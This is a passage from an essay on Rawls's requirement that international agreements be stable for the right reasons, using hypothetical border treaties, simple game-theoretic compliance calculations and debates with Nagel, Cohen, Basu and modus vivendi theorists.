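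Suppose three coastal states agree to keep warships out of a strait they share. When they sign, none is strong enough to control the strait, so each gains from keeping the others out. Twenty years later, one has the largest fleet in the region, another has found gas under the seabed, and new submarines can pass through unnoticed. Each change gives at least one state a new reason to break the agreement. If the state with the large fleet stayed out only because that served its interests, it will now send its ships in. When neither its neighbours nor any court can stop it, the agreement survives only if that state still thinks it has an obligation to the others to stay out.

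Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it restricts the argument to agreements meant to last, which excludes, for example, a one-day exchange of prisoners. The other three premises are claims about how states behave, so game theory, research on national loyalty and the record of past treaties can all count for or against them. Premise 4 is especially easy to challenge because it contains the word "only". A state might also stay out of the strait from habit, or because its own courts enforce the treaty as domestic law.

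Acceptance may not be enough either. A state that accepts terms as fair has a reason to keep them even when they no longer serve its interests, but it loses that reason if the terms become unfair. If pirates moved into the strait and attacked only one country's shipping, that country could sincerely say that the ban on warships had become unfair to it. A lasting agreement would therefore also need a way to revise its terms.

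### What "voluntary" and "must" can mean

A state's compliance may be voluntary in the sense that nobody coerces the state. This is hard to judge because a state can be formally free to leave an agreement and still have no real choice. Walton (2009), in *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, calls an institution non-voluntary if its members have no reasonable alternative to staying in. His example is the World Trade Organization, whose members may withdraw but would then lose their right to equal treatment in trade and find it harder to get aid from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Walton noted in 2009 that members continually complained about the rules but none had ever tried to leave.

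Compliance may also be voluntary in the sense that it serves a state's interests without any outside enforcer. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party does best to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. The three coastal states begin with such an agreement if each stays out because it expects the others to send in their own ships if it violated the agreement.

Compliance is voluntary in the sense that matters for Rawls's test only when a state complies because it accepts the terms as fair. This doesn't depend on whether the state joined freely. A small state that signed under the threat of a blockade may later decide that the terms were fair, while a large state that joined freely may comply only because it calculates that doing so is in its interest. So a treaty that states keep without being forced has passed a much weaker test than Rawls's.

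The word "must" is equally ambiguous. It might mean that an agreement without voluntary compliance is unjust. But whether an agreement is just depends mainly on its terms and on how the parties reached them. A fair treaty remains fair even if a state complies only because it fears retaliation, though we may think less of that state.

The requirement is false as a general rule if it instead means that an agreement is not worth making unless the parties will comply voluntarily. A ceasefire that two exhausted armies keep only until they have recovered may still save thousands of lives. When an agreement's collapse would leave those who kept it worse off than if they had never signed, however, the agreement is worth making only if it is likely to last. A state would be worse off in this way if it scrapped its fleet under a treaty and then found that its neighbour had kept one.

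The four premises support only the claim that an agreement needs voluntary compliance to last. This claim is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong.

### Is a treaty the kind of thing Rawls was testing?

Rawls applied his principles of justice to what he called the "basic structure" of a society, its main political and economic institutions taken together, rather than to every deal that people make. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, explains one of his reasons. A long series of fair transactions can change the distribution of wealth so much that later transactions are no longer fair, even though nobody has cheated. Buyers and sellers cannot foresee these effects, and requiring them to try would be an excessive burden. Rawls therefore made institutions such as tax and property law responsible for keeping background conditions fair, so that individuals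 could make their own deals within the rules.

A treaty looks more like one of these deals than like a basic structure. If the comparison holds, the stability requirement applies to the general rule that peoples keep their treaties, which is one of Rawls's eight principles. A particular treaty on naval passage or fishing would not have to generate its own support.

The political philosopher Brian Barry took a similar view of trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* quotes his remark that prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons without forming a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. Barry thought that justice in exchange requires only a fair return. Abizadeh replies that nobody can tell what a fair return is unless the background conditions are already just. This reply is especially strong for agreements among states,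 because the world has no equivalent of a national tax system to correct unjust background conditions. States have to rely largely on treaties to keep their relations fair, so they cannot assume a fair background each time they negotiate a new treaty.

Some treaties also create institutions. The WTO settles disputes among its members, including those that had no part in founding it, and shapes the laws under which their citizens live. Rawls's reasons for wanting stability apply fairly well to such an institution, because people who inherit rules they did not choose and cannot easily escape need a better reason to support them than that their predecessors found them profitable. His reasons apply less well to a five-year gas supply contract.

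The other difficulty is that few important treaties are made only among what Rawls called well-ordered peoples, meaning liberal and decent ones. His claims about stability among peoples belong to his ideal theory, which describes relations among such peoples when they follow principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal case is a world made up entirely of well-ordered peoples. His non-ideal theory deals with outlaw states and burdened societies.

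Rawls thought that ideal theory still mattered in a world like ours. He called the Society of Peoples a "realistic utopia", meaning a social world people could achieve, given human nature as it is and laws as they might be. In the introduction to *The Law of Peoples*, he contrasted this idea with the view of E. H. Carr, the historian who criticised the utopian thinking of British and French politicians between the world wars. Carr saw reasonable political opinion as a compromise between power and morality. Rawls rejected the compromise because its terms would depend on who had power, and he wanted justice to set limits on power.

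So a negotiator can treat stability for the right reasons as something to work towards, even with a partner who is far from it. But Rawls gave no reason to think that a treaty with an outlaw state will fail unless that state comes to care about fairness. His account is also in tension with the four-premise argument. Rawls expected peoples to develop allegiance to just rules under favourable conditions, after watching one another comply for some time. The argument appeals to acceptance because power shifts, interests diverge and nobody can enforce the terms. Rawls's account gives the least reason to expect acceptance to develop under these unfavourable conditions.

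### Whose acceptance counts

A state's attitude to a treaty consists only of the attitudes of the people who act for it or can hold it to account. Suppose the president of one of the coastal states signs the treaty because she thinks it fair, and then loses the next election. If nobody else in the country shared her view, its compliance now depends on whether her successor finds the treaty useful.

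Rawls thought citizens would come to support just institutions by growing up under them. This is plausible for a constitution or a school system, which people encounter throughout their lives. But hardly anyone grows up under a treaty on naval passage in the same sense, and most citizens will never hear of it. They can still acquire a general conviction that their country should keep fair agreements, and apply it when a breach becomes news.

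Some breaches never become news. If a submarine passes through the strait at night, only its crew and a few people in the defence ministry know. The treaty then depends on whether any of them would refuse the order or report it. Officials are a smaller group than the electorate, so their support for a particular set of terms should be easier to win. It is also easier to lose, because a new government can replace its admirals. In an autocracy, where voters cannot remove the government, a change of ruler may remove everyone whose acceptance mattered.

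The requirement is less demanding for a treaty than for a society. Rawls's well-ordered society needs nearly all its citizens to have a sense of justice, while a treaty needs enough of the people who could stop a breach to accept its terms. Who could stop a breach depends on how visible it would be and who controls the government.

### Nagel on justice without a sovereign

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel doubted that standards of justice apply to relations among states at all. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, summarise his article "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) as claiming that there is no justice outside the state. Walton finds two arguments for this claim, one about assurance and one about authority.

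Nagel took the argument about assurance from Hobbes. Rules of justice achieve their purpose only if almost everyone follows them, and a small number of defectors can make the system collapse. Even people who want to be just therefore need a sovereign that gives everyone an incentive to conform. The world has no sovereign, so Nagel concluded that it cannot have justice either. This argument directly threatens premise 4. If Nagel is right, states that accept a treaty as fair will still hold back because they cannot rely on the others. Voluntary compliance could not make up for the lack of an enforcer, since it would itself depend on one.

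Nagel's argument about authority is that a state makes laws in its citizens' name and demands their active cooperation in upholding them. Because citizens are both subject to the laws and supposed to be their joint authors, each is entitled to ask why the system does not treat them as an equal. Nagel thought that international institutions neither act in individuals' name nor demand this cooperation from them, and he saw these institutions as bargains among governments seeking their own advantage. He accepted that we have humanitarian duties to foreigners and must respect their basic rights, but he denied that we owe them socio-economic justice.

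Abizadeh's distinction about the basic structure helps answer the argument about assurance. Some followers of Rawls hold that distributive justice stops at national borders because the world has no basic structure. Abizadeh replies that justice may need a basic structure only as a means of meeting demands that people already have, in which case the demands remain without one. If the best means is unavailable, people should use the next best. A sovereign could also be only a means, and the demands would then remain without a sovereign too. Similarly, sick people in a village without a doctor still need treatment, which gives the village a reason to find one. Walton makes a similar point about enforcement, arguing that even if justice needs an enforcer and the world lacks one, it may follow that states should create one.

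These replies show that the demands of justice can extend beyond the state, but not that states will meet them in the meantime, and this practical problem is the one that matters for a treaty. Walton partly addresses it by questioning whether enforcement is absent. The WTO's dispute system imposed heavy penalties on the European Community over its banana imports and its ban on hormone-treated beef. By July 2002 the system had investigated 181 disputes, and Walton cites an estimate that governments implemented 83% of the rulings.

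This is a good record for a body with no police, but it is weaker evidence about powerful states. Walton concedes that the penalties can be seen as measures that one member takes against another. On that view, a small economy has little to threaten a large one with. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. The WTO does not refute premise 3, because a powerful state can disable its enforcement in this way.

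Another weakness of Nagel's argument about assurance is that it would also rule out constitutional government. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Daryl Levinson's 2024 book *Law for Leviathan*, describes the strict Hobbesian view that a sovereign state is the only source of law and so cannot be subject to it. Yet governments leave office after losing elections and obey their own courts, although no higher power could make them. Judges, soldiers, parties and voters each do their part because they expect the others to do theirs. If they can assure one another this way, a sovereign is not the only source of assurance.

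States that are willing to comply don't know whether the others are complying, and inspectors can tell them even without the power to punish anyone. If the three coastal states let a neutral team watch the strait, each can see that the others are keeping their ships out. But inspection doesn't help when violations can't be detected, as with the new submarines. Nagel's pessimism may be justified for such agreements, even though his general argument fails.

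Abizadeh objects that the argument about authority has perverse implications. If a ruler owes justice only to people in whose name he claims to act, a tyrant can escape its demands by using naked force and claiming nothing. Similarly, a state that dictated terms to a weaker neighbour would owe it less justification than one that created a common institution with it. Nagel himself wrote that an institution "one has no choice about joining" must offer terms that meet a higher standard. If Walton is right about the costs of leaving the WTO, some treaties create institutions of this kind and must therefore have fair terms. Neither side of this debate settles the separate question of whether members will keep fair terms because they are fair.

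### Cohen on justice and rules of regulation

Nagel thought that justice depends on institutions, but the political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls had tied justice too closely to them. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen distinguished principles of justice from "rules of regulation", which people adopt to order their common affairs. He thought that people choosing rules of regulation should consider costs, whether others will obey, and other practical matters, but he denied that any of this bears on what justice is. A society might be just now even if everyone expects it to become unjust later. On this view, Rawls was wrong to treat a reason for adopting a rule as a reason to think the rule just.

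Suppose an equal division of the gas under the strait would be fair, but the strongest of the three states will honour only a division that gives it half. A treaty that gives it half might last longer than a fair one, but Cohen would say that this does not make it fairer. Rawls could agree, since he did not recommend adjusting terms to suit the strong, and a treaty that the weaker states kept only because they had no alternative would not be stable for the right reasons. Rawls and Cohen disagree when fair-minded people could not sustain a principle even under favourable conditions. Rawls would take this as a reason to reconsider the principle, while Cohen would say that it might still be true.

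Larmore (2014) suggests a reply on Rawls's behalf. He describes an approach that treats the permanent features of political life as the problems political philosophy has to solve, and looks for principles that define the legitimate use of power. He insists that this approach is just as normative even though it starts from facts. If the temptation to defect is one of those permanent features, a principle that nobody could sustain does not solve the problem people wanted principles to solve. Cohen would answer that justice need not solve any practical problem, and it is hard to see what could settle the disagreement.

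Cohen's objection matters much less for treaties than for theories of justice. A treaty is plainly a rule of regulation in his sense, because governments adopt it to achieve something, and it fails if it collapses before they have achieved it. Cohen could therefore accept that negotiators should care a great deal about whether a treaty will last. But his objection still rules out inferring that the terms are fair because the parties accept them. The three coastal states might all sincerely think their treaty fair while it ruins a landlocked neighbour that was never invited to the talks.

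### Climate change as a worked case

Stability can also help determine what an agreement should require. Rawls's eight principles do not mention climate change, but Kim's interpretation of *The Law of Peoples* suggests how to derive a principle that covers it. On this interpretation, the theory as a whole serves the stability of liberal societies.

The derivation begins with a gap in Rawls's account of territory. Rawls made each people responsible for its own land and for the land's capacity to support it in perpetuity. He argued that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for looking after it and bears the loss if it fails to. No one has this responsibility for the atmosphere. A country that burns coal bears only a small part of the resulting damage, and another country can look after its farmland perfectly and still lose it to drought. Abizadeh shows that this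 kind of harm does not require trade or contact by imagining two closed societies, one of which pollutes the atmosphere or poisons the lakes downstream because it refuses to coordinate with the other.

The next step in Kim's approach is to ask what liberal societies need to remain stable. If warming beyond a certain level would cause floods, crop failures and displacement on a scale that just institutions could not survive, liberal peoples have reason to agree to a limit that keeps warming below that level. The resulting principle sets a threshold and does not require peoples to maximise welfare, or to keep cutting emissions for the sake of stability once their institutions are safe. It also does not determine how much each country should cut, since many ways of dividing the cuts would keep warming below the threshold.

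In this derivation, the stability requirement applies to societies, and the treaty is a means of protecting them. The free-rider problem arises again because a government could accept every step and still prefer to leave the cuts to others, since its own emissions make little difference to whether its institutions survive. Walton cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries, as a case in which the defection of a few made cooperation break down. A shared interest in a stable climate gives countries a reason to want the treaty, but to comply with it they need either to accept their own shares of the work as fair or to expect that others would respond to a breach in ways that removed any advantage from it.

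## Is an agreement that states keep only out of self-interest unstable?

Rawls's model of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two rival states (*Political Liberalism*, p. 147, in a passage first published in his 1987 essay *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*). He writes that prudent negotiators will make such a treaty an "equilibrium point", which neither state would gain by violating. He counts a state's interest in its reputation for honouring treaties among its reasons to comply.

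Rawls still thought such a treaty unstable, because either state may break it when conditions change. He thought the same of a society that rests only on a convergence of interests, and called its unity "only apparent". He opened the 1987 essay with the stronger claim that a justification resting on self-interest or group interest alone cannot be stable, even with skilful constitutional design.

The four-premise argument for voluntary compliance depends on this view, since its second premise is that compliance from interest alone does not survive shifts in power, interests and technology. But conditions always change in small ways, and Rawls does not say how large a change must be before a self-interested state breaks an agreement. We can work this out for a simple case.

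### How large a change breaks a treaty

Two countries agree to keep artillery out of a valley on their border, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets 3 that year from safe roads and lower military spending. If one moves its guns in while the other complies, it gets 5 because it commands the valley, and the other gets 0. If both move in, each gets 1. These numbers are arbitrary, and they leave out any concern a country has with how well its rival is doing. In a single year, each country does better by moving its guns in, whether or not the other complies, so a one-year treaty would fail.

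Over many years, a country also has to consider what the other will do after a breach. Suppose each complies until the other breaches the agreement, then moves its guns in permanently. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a country gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If *d* is 0.7, a benefit of 10 next year counts as much as a benefit of 7 now. A government that expects to lose office soon and doesn't care what happens afterwards has a low *d*.

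A country that goes on complying gets 3 every year, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). If it breaks the treaty, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good as breach when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 0.5.

A country therefore complies if it gives next year at least half the weight it gives this year. If both countries do, the agreement is self-enforcing. The economist Lester Telser analysed agreements of this kind in 1980.

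More generally, let *C* be the yearly benefit of mutual compliance, *B* the benefit of breaching while the other country complies, and *F* the yearly benefit once the treaty has collapsed. If *B* > *C* > *F*, a country complies when *d* ≥ (*B* − *C*)/(*B* − *F*).

Now suppose one country doubles its army and buys longer-range guns. Moving in first would bring it 7, and it would get 2 in each year of rivalry that followed. The threshold rises to 0.8. If this country has a *d* of 0.7, it kept the treaty before the shift but breaks it now, because compliance is worth 10 to it in total and breach about 11.7. This is the kind of breach Rawls predicted, since the country's goals and the terms of the treaty are the same as before.

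If the new guns had raised the benefit of breach only to 6 and left the fallback at 1, the threshold would have been 0.6, and the country would have kept complying.

| Situation | Benefit of breach against a complier | Fallback | Lowest *d* at which the country complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original treaty | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small shift in power | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Large shift in power | 7 | 2 | 0.8 |
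| Breach brings a lasting advantage | 7 | 3 or more | None |

So Rawls was right that a self-interested treaty depends on circumstances, but it can have a margin of safety. Negotiators can widen the margin, for example by tearing up the roads into the valley so that guns would take months to arrive. The countries could also renegotiate after the large shift. If the weaker country pays the stronger one 0.5 at the end of each year in which it has complied, the stronger country's threshold falls to 0.7 and the weaker country's rises to about 0.63. Both will then comply if each has a *d* of 0.7, although the treaty's terms will have changed to follow the balance of power.

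Neither remedy is much use when a breach brings a lasting advantage. If the stronger country could seize the heights above the valley and get 3 or more every year from then on, it would lose nothing when the treaty collapsed, and no value of *d* below 1 would make it comply. Usually a country that cares more about the future is a more reliable partner. But if the fallback is 4, a country gains more from breach the more weight it gives to later years. (Limits on frontier AI raise this worry in an acute form.)

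The treaty's stability also depends on whether the countries can foresee the shift. If both know that the stronger one will break the treaty in ten years, neither has anything to gain by complying in year nine, so both will break it then. By the same reasoning they will break it in year eight, and so on back to the first year. McKittrick-Sweitzer described a similar danger in her example of a declining country that fights while it still can. But the treaty can survive if nobody knows when the shift will come. A country with a *d* of 0.7 will comply until the shift if the chance of one in any year is at most two in seven, provided that both countries notice the shift immediately and then treat the treaty as over.

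Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available, and a milder one may be enough. Under the original terms, the offender gains an extra 2 in the year of the breach and loses 2 in each year of retaliation. A single year of retaliation can't deter a breach, because the offender gives next year's loss less weight than this year's gain. Two years are enough if *d* is at least about 0.62. Slow detection is a more serious problem. If a breach stays hidden for a second year, the offender gets 5 twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold under permanent retaliation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so a country with a *d* of 0.7 would cheat.

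### What a sense of justice would add

Rawls's remedy is for countries to accept the terms as fair. The simplest way to add this to the example is a one-off penalty, such as shame or guilt, that a country suffers if it breaks fair terms the other is keeping. After the large shift, breach was worth 5/3 more than compliance to the stronger country, so a penalty of at least 5/3 would make it comply again. That is less than a quarter of the 7 it would get in the year of the breach. A modest attachment to fairness can therefore save a treaty when self-interest falls only slightly short of securing compliance.

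Other equally serious consequences would have the same effect, such as damage to the country's reputation, a ruling by its own courts, or a public outcry over the cost of war. This weakens premise 4, that where interest and enforcement fail, states will comply only if they accept the terms as fair.

The one-off cost also leaves out most of what Rawls meant by a sense of justice, because a country can weigh a cost against a gain. If the benefit of breach rose from 7 to 10, the cost would have to be almost 4.7 to prevent it, and a country that felt less than that would move its guns in. Rawls's just citizen always gives justice priority and so rules out the breach without weighing the cost against the benefit. A people in his sense also would not regard the valley as a gain if cheating were the only way to get it.

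A fixed cost doesn't depend on how the countries have treated each other. But if Rawls was right that trust grows as cooperation succeeds, a treaty that had worked for thirty years would withstand a larger shift in power than the same treaty in its second year. A sense of justice also includes a willingness to make amends. A country that had broken the treaty might withdraw its guns and pay compensation, which would give the other country a reason to stop retaliating.

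The arithmetic does not determine which terms are fair. The weaker country may see its yearly payment of 0.5 as extortion. It would then feel no guilt about breaking the treaty and would again comply only out of self-interest.

### Why willing parties still need verification

Two countries that both accept the terms face a different problem, because each would now rather comply than breach as long as the other complies. If both comply, each gets 4. A country that moves in while the other complies gets only 3, because it dislikes breaking its word, and the country that complies alone still gets 0. If both move in, each gets 1.

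Neither is tempted to cheat a neighbour it trusts. But if each expects the other to move in, both will, because 1 is better than 0. This is the assurance problem, and what a country does depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to the other's compliance. Complying brings it 4*p* on average, and moving in brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Complying is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.5.

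A willing country that puts the chance of the other side complying at 40% will therefore break a treaty that it would prefer to keep. Inspectors can change its mind even if they miss many violations. If they find hidden guns 80% of the time, never raise a false alarm, and report that the valley is clear, the estimate should rise to about 77%, provided that countries tend to do the same from one year to the next. This is because a complier always gets a clean report, while a cheat gets one only a fifth of the time. Even inspectors who found hidden guns only a third of the time would raise the estimate to 50%, which is just enough for the willing country to keep the treaty.

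A country needs more assurance that the other side will comply when complying alone is dangerous. If the other side could use the valley to invade, so that a country complying alone got −6 instead of 0, a willing country would comply only if it thought the other side at least 87.5% likely to comply. McKittrick-Sweitzer, drawing on a 1989 analysis by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, argues that a party to a modus vivendi is unlikely to hold back when its existence is at stake, even if it has ethical qualms. Given the calculation above, the same seems true of parties that start out willing. Countries that accept the terms still need verification, because neither can see whether the other accepts them.

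Self-interested countries need verification for a different reason, so that retaliation follows a breach quickly enough to deter it.

### Can self-interest produce robust cooperation?

Rawls distinguished rational from reasonable political reasoning. People reason rationally when they work out what would serve their own ends, and reasonably when they ask what terms would be fair to everyone. He thought that only reasonable citizens could be relied on to restrain themselves, compromise and consider the interests of others. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls underestimated rational citizens. She accepts his definition of a modus vivendi, in which citizens support democracy only out of self-interest, and asks whether such an arrangement would be as fragile as he supposed.

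Basu draws on political scientists' models of "self-enforcing democracy". The party that wins an election could cancel the next one, and the party that loses could take up arms. In the models, both keep to the constitution because each expects to do better over the long run by competing in elections. Basu takes four conditions for this from the political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast. The constitution must limit the government. Citizens must expect to be better off under it than without it. They must be willing to defend it against violations, including violations of other people's rights, and coordinate when they do.

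A self-interested citizen has a reason to defend her opponents' rights, because if she stays silent when the government bans their newspaper, they will have no reason to help when it bans hers. So she opposes the ban, even if her own party proposed it. She also accepts losing votes and agrees to compromises that give her opponents a reason to stay in the system. Basu argues that this conduct is functionally equivalent to what Rawls called the cooperative virtues. Basu borrows the political theorist Danielle Allen's distinction between "rivalrous" self-interest, which disregards the effects on others, and "equitable" self-interest, which gives high priority to preserving relationships.

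The argument rebuts Rawls's claim that a self-interested democracy must fail when power changes hands. It is weaker as an argument about how often such democracies would last, because part of it is true by definition. A democracy counts as self-enforcing only if every significant group has enough reason to comply, whether or not it holds power, and Basu accepts that unforeseen events can remove those reasons. Equitable self-interest is also ambiguous. A citizen who preserves a relationship for its benefits may abandon it when the benefits fall. If she values it for its own sake, she may be closer to Rawls's reasonable citizen than to his rational one.

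Basu does not think her defence of self-interested democracies applies to treaties, so it does not challenge Rawls's view of them. She objects to his comparison between a democracy and a treaty because power means different things in the two cases. In a democracy, power is control of the government, which the constitution creates, limits and transfers. Citizens know this when they accept the constitution, and the party that loses this year can hope to win in four years. States' power comes mostly from outside their treaties, and no election will return it to the weaker side. A single powerful state can also destroy a treaty by leaving it, whereas an individual cannot overturn a democracy alone because the police and other citizens would stop them.

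But one part of her argument applies even without a government. In the valley, other countries in the region might join the retaliation by closing their markets to the offender. If this lowered the stronger country's fallback from 2 to 1, its threshold after the large shift would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67, and with a *d* of 0.7 it would comply again. The other countries would have the same reason to join in as Basu's citizens, since a country that ignores a neighbour's plight can't expect help later.

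This reason is strongest for small countries that expect to need help, since a great power may never need any. Retaliation is also expensive, and each country would prefer to leave it to the others, so the free-rider problem reappears among the countries that are supposed to enforce the treaty. Still, an agreement among thirty states that all depend on one another's trade resembles Basu's democracy more than Rawls's treaty between two rivals does. Rawls's model may therefore make self-interested agreements look more fragile than many of them are.

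### What the defenders of modus vivendi defend

Some political philosophers think a modus vivendi is a better aim than the consensus Rawls wanted. John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people will always hold conflicting values, including rival ideals of justice, and that we should judge a regime by how well it enables them to negotiate these conflicts. If he is right, the demand that everyone accept the same principles as fair assumes they agree about justice, which is one of the matters in dispute. This objection is even stronger for states. A rich country and a poor one may never agree on how to divide fishing rights fairly, but they can still agree on a catch limit.

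Fabian Wendt defends such arrangements mainly for the sake of peace. Rossi (2010) quotes John Horton at length in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*. Horton thinks that opponents sometimes accept an outcome more readily as a rough compromise, in which everyone has gained and conceded something, than as the result of principled deliberation. He rejects Rawls's description of a modus vivendi as an unstable balance of forces and calls it "a mix of morality and power".

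Basu points out that many of these writers mean something different from Rawls by a modus vivendi. Rawls defined it by its basis in self-interest, while they allow the parties to be moved by culture, norms and personal values too. She adds that Horton and Wendt share Rawls's low opinion of agreements founded on self-interest alone. So their work doesn't show that such agreements are stable, but it does suggest that Rawls's two categories leave out many real treaties. A government may keep a border agreement partly because war would be expensive, partly because it gave its word, and partly because its officials are used to the border, without believing that the border is just.

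Schweitzer (2018), in *Motives and Modus Vivendi*, reports that contemporary defenders of modus vivendi see little importance in the distinction between moral and nonmoral reasons when people construct terms of peaceful coexistence. She argues that an account of how a modus vivendi emerges should include mutuality as well as the usual values of peace and security. The defenders have a point about peaceful coexistence, since a village benefits from not being shelled whatever the motive. But motives matter for predicting what a government will do after a shift in power.

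Gerald Gaus gave a narrower definition, which Rossi also quotes. In a modus vivendi, the agreement benefits both parties, gives neither everything it wants, and divides the gains according to their relative power. Each party complies only as long as it thinks that this is the best deal it can get or that a better one would not be worth the effort. The yearly payment in the valley fits this definition. Such an agreement can survive some small shifts in power, because a country that could now get slightly better terms may decide that reopening the talks is not worth the effort.

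Rossi doubts that a modus vivendi can make political authority legitimate for anyone who thinks legitimacy requires free consent. Almost unrestricted bargaining lets the strong use their advantages, and the resulting agreement need not respect the freedom and equality that made consent seem important. So we can't infer from a treaty's long life that the weaker party freely accepted it.

Both sides of this debate also use "stable" loosely. In *Three Concepts of Political Stability* (2017), Kevin Vallier used a computer model of interacting agents to distinguish three properties. A society has durability if it keeps a high level of trust and cooperation over time, balance if that level varies little in the short run, and immunity if it can resist disruption by people who don't comply.

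An agreement can have some of these properties without the others. When permanent retaliation deters both countries from moving into the valley, cooperation is high and doesn't vary. But if there is a 5% chance each year that a mistaken report will trigger the retaliation, the treaty has about a 64% chance of collapsing within twenty years. If retaliation instead ends after two years, it deters less and cooperation will sometimes be interrupted, but the treaty can recover from the mistake, so it has less balance and more immunity. Rawls counts a scheme as stable even if it is sometimes violated, as long as it tends to restore itself. His definition is closest to immunity, and self-interested parties can achieve a fair amount of immunity by limiting their retaliation.

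### From modus vivendi to consensus

Rawls himself thought that a modus vivendi could turn into something better, as religious toleration did. In the 1987 essay, Rawls explains how citizens who accept a liberal constitution only to avoid civil war might come to support it for its own sake. Part of his explanation is what the constitution does for them:

- It settles basic rights and takes them off the political agenda, so that nobody has to worry that opponents will reopen them after gaining power.
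- It calls for public arguments simple enough that citizens can check them and need not suspect a trick.
- It encourages habits of compromise and a willingness to meet others halfway.

Citizens also discover that a society can hold together without a shared religion. After centuries of intolerance, it had seemed obvious that it could not, and nobody could know otherwise until some societies had tried. Rawls adds that it is hard to believe that people with whom we have long cooperated on fair terms are damned. In *Political Liberalism*, he added a stage between the modus vivendi and the overlapping consensus, the "constitutional consensus". At this stage, citizens accept certain political rights and democratic procedures on principle but have not yet agreed on a deeper conception of justice.

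Something similar could happen in the valley, through the process Rawls calls moral learning. At first, each army keeps its guns out of the valley because it fears the response. After twenty years, a generation of officers has never planned to move them in. A complete ban on artillery is easier to check than a ban on artillery "beyond the needs of defence", so the countries have had few quarrels over what it means. Governments that once believed they had to control the valley to be safe have found that they can be safe without doing so.

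This path creates a difficulty for Rawls's original claim. Basu observes that democratic institutions can change citizens' motives only if they first work effectively as a modus vivendi for a sustained period. If self-interested arrangements were as precarious as Rawls suggests, few would last long enough to do this. Rawls therefore needs the weaker claim, supported by the valley example, that self-interest can sustain an agreement for a long time and through moderate changes, but not through every large or lasting shift in power. Premise 2 of the argument for voluntary compliance needs to be weakened in the same way.

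Rawls also conceded that people who accept toleration only as a modus vivendi do little damage as long as they are a small minority and seem likely to remain one, since everyone else is confident that power will stay with those who accept the principle for its own sake. A treaty might likewise survive with a few members that comply only out of self-interest. But among states, a minority should be measured by power rather than number, since one self-interested superpower could matter more than fifty small states that comply willingly.

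A country's motive can also change back. Rawls compared the cooperative virtues to capital, which builds up slowly and depreciates unless people keep renewing it. A country may purge the officers who grew up with the treaty or elect a leader who regards it as a humiliation. It would then comply only out of self-interest again, and the other country might not find out until the next shift in power.

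The comparison with religious toleration is also imperfect, because in Rawls's story the constitution satisfies liberal principles from the start and only the citizens' reasons for supporting it change. A treaty that merely records the balance of power may contain no fair terms for anyone to come to accept. The country that gives up 0.5 a year in return for its neighbour's restraint can comply for decades and still be waiting for a chance to stop. So negotiators who hope a treaty will outlast the interests behind it have a reason to make its terms fair at the beginning, when both sides would still keep it only out of self-interest.

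## Does national identification weaken the motive to comply?

Fair terms can sustain a treaty only if the people who decide whether their country complies care about fairness to foreigners. Most of these people also identify with a nation, meaning that they see themselves as members of it and give special weight to its standing and to their fellow members. If this leaves them with too little motive to keep fair terms at their own country's expense, their acceptance of the terms cannot sustain a treaty where interest and enforcement fail.

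Suppose several countries agree to export a tenth of the vaccine they make in any pandemic. When one comes, people living near a vaccine factory will see doses flown abroad while their own parents are still waiting. They may have thought the terms fair when nobody was ill, but the agreement now depends on whether they will allow the exports.

### Affinity among peoples

Rawls considered a similar worry when he discussed the duty to assist burdened societies (*The Law of Peoples*, section 15.5). A people may need some affinity with foreigners, a sense of cohesion and closeness, before it will make sacrifices for them. Fellow citizens acquire affinity by living under one government and sharing institutions every day. Peoples with separate languages, religions and cultures have much less in common, and Rawls thought it legitimate to doubt whether even liberal peoples would feel close enough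 to support the duty.

Rawls thought that affinity naturally weakens as institutions cover a larger area and cultural distances grow. In note 44 he wrote that this happens because people learn moral attitudes best through institutions that their whole society shares. He concluded that this way of learning limits what the Law of Peoples can reasonably demand. A rule that people could follow only if they felt as close to foreigners as to their compatriots would have no place in a realistic utopia.

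But Rawls thought that affinity can grow. Peoples may at first want other countries to be well governed only because well-governed countries make safe neighbours. As they work together in common institutions, they come to care about one another's culture and way of life, and become willing to make sacrifices for one another. Eventually they act on shared principles as well as from self-interest and mutual care. Rawls wrote that the circle of peoples who care about one another is relatively narrow today but that we should never regard it as fixed.

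If affinity can grow, the limits in note 44 can change. A duty that is too demanding for two peoples in their first decade of cooperation may be reasonable in their fifth. But people need affinity to support common institutions, and those institutions are also what produce it. The obvious starting point is therefore an institution that both peoples would want even without affinity. Two countries might begin with a joint storm-warning service and only later set up a fund through which the luckier one compensates the other for flood damage.

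The duty of assistance also demands more motivation than most treaties do. A people that assists another gives something up and may get nothing back, whereas a country that keeps its warships out of a strait gets its neighbours' restraint in return. A country can keep fair terms with a people it feels no closeness to, just as a person can repay a debt to a neighbour she dislikes. Affinity matters most when a treaty requires one side to bear a loss, as the vaccine agreement does for whichever country has the factory.

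### Proper patriotism and the statesman

Rawls thought it good for people to be attached to their own culture and at home in its public life, and he took this as a reason to leave peoples considerable room for self-determination. A person with what he called "proper patriotism" is loyal to her country and ready to defend its legitimate claims, but she also fully respects other peoples' legitimate claims. She might insist on proof that the other vaccine producers are exporting their share, but she would not argue that her country may keep every dose simply because its own factory made it.

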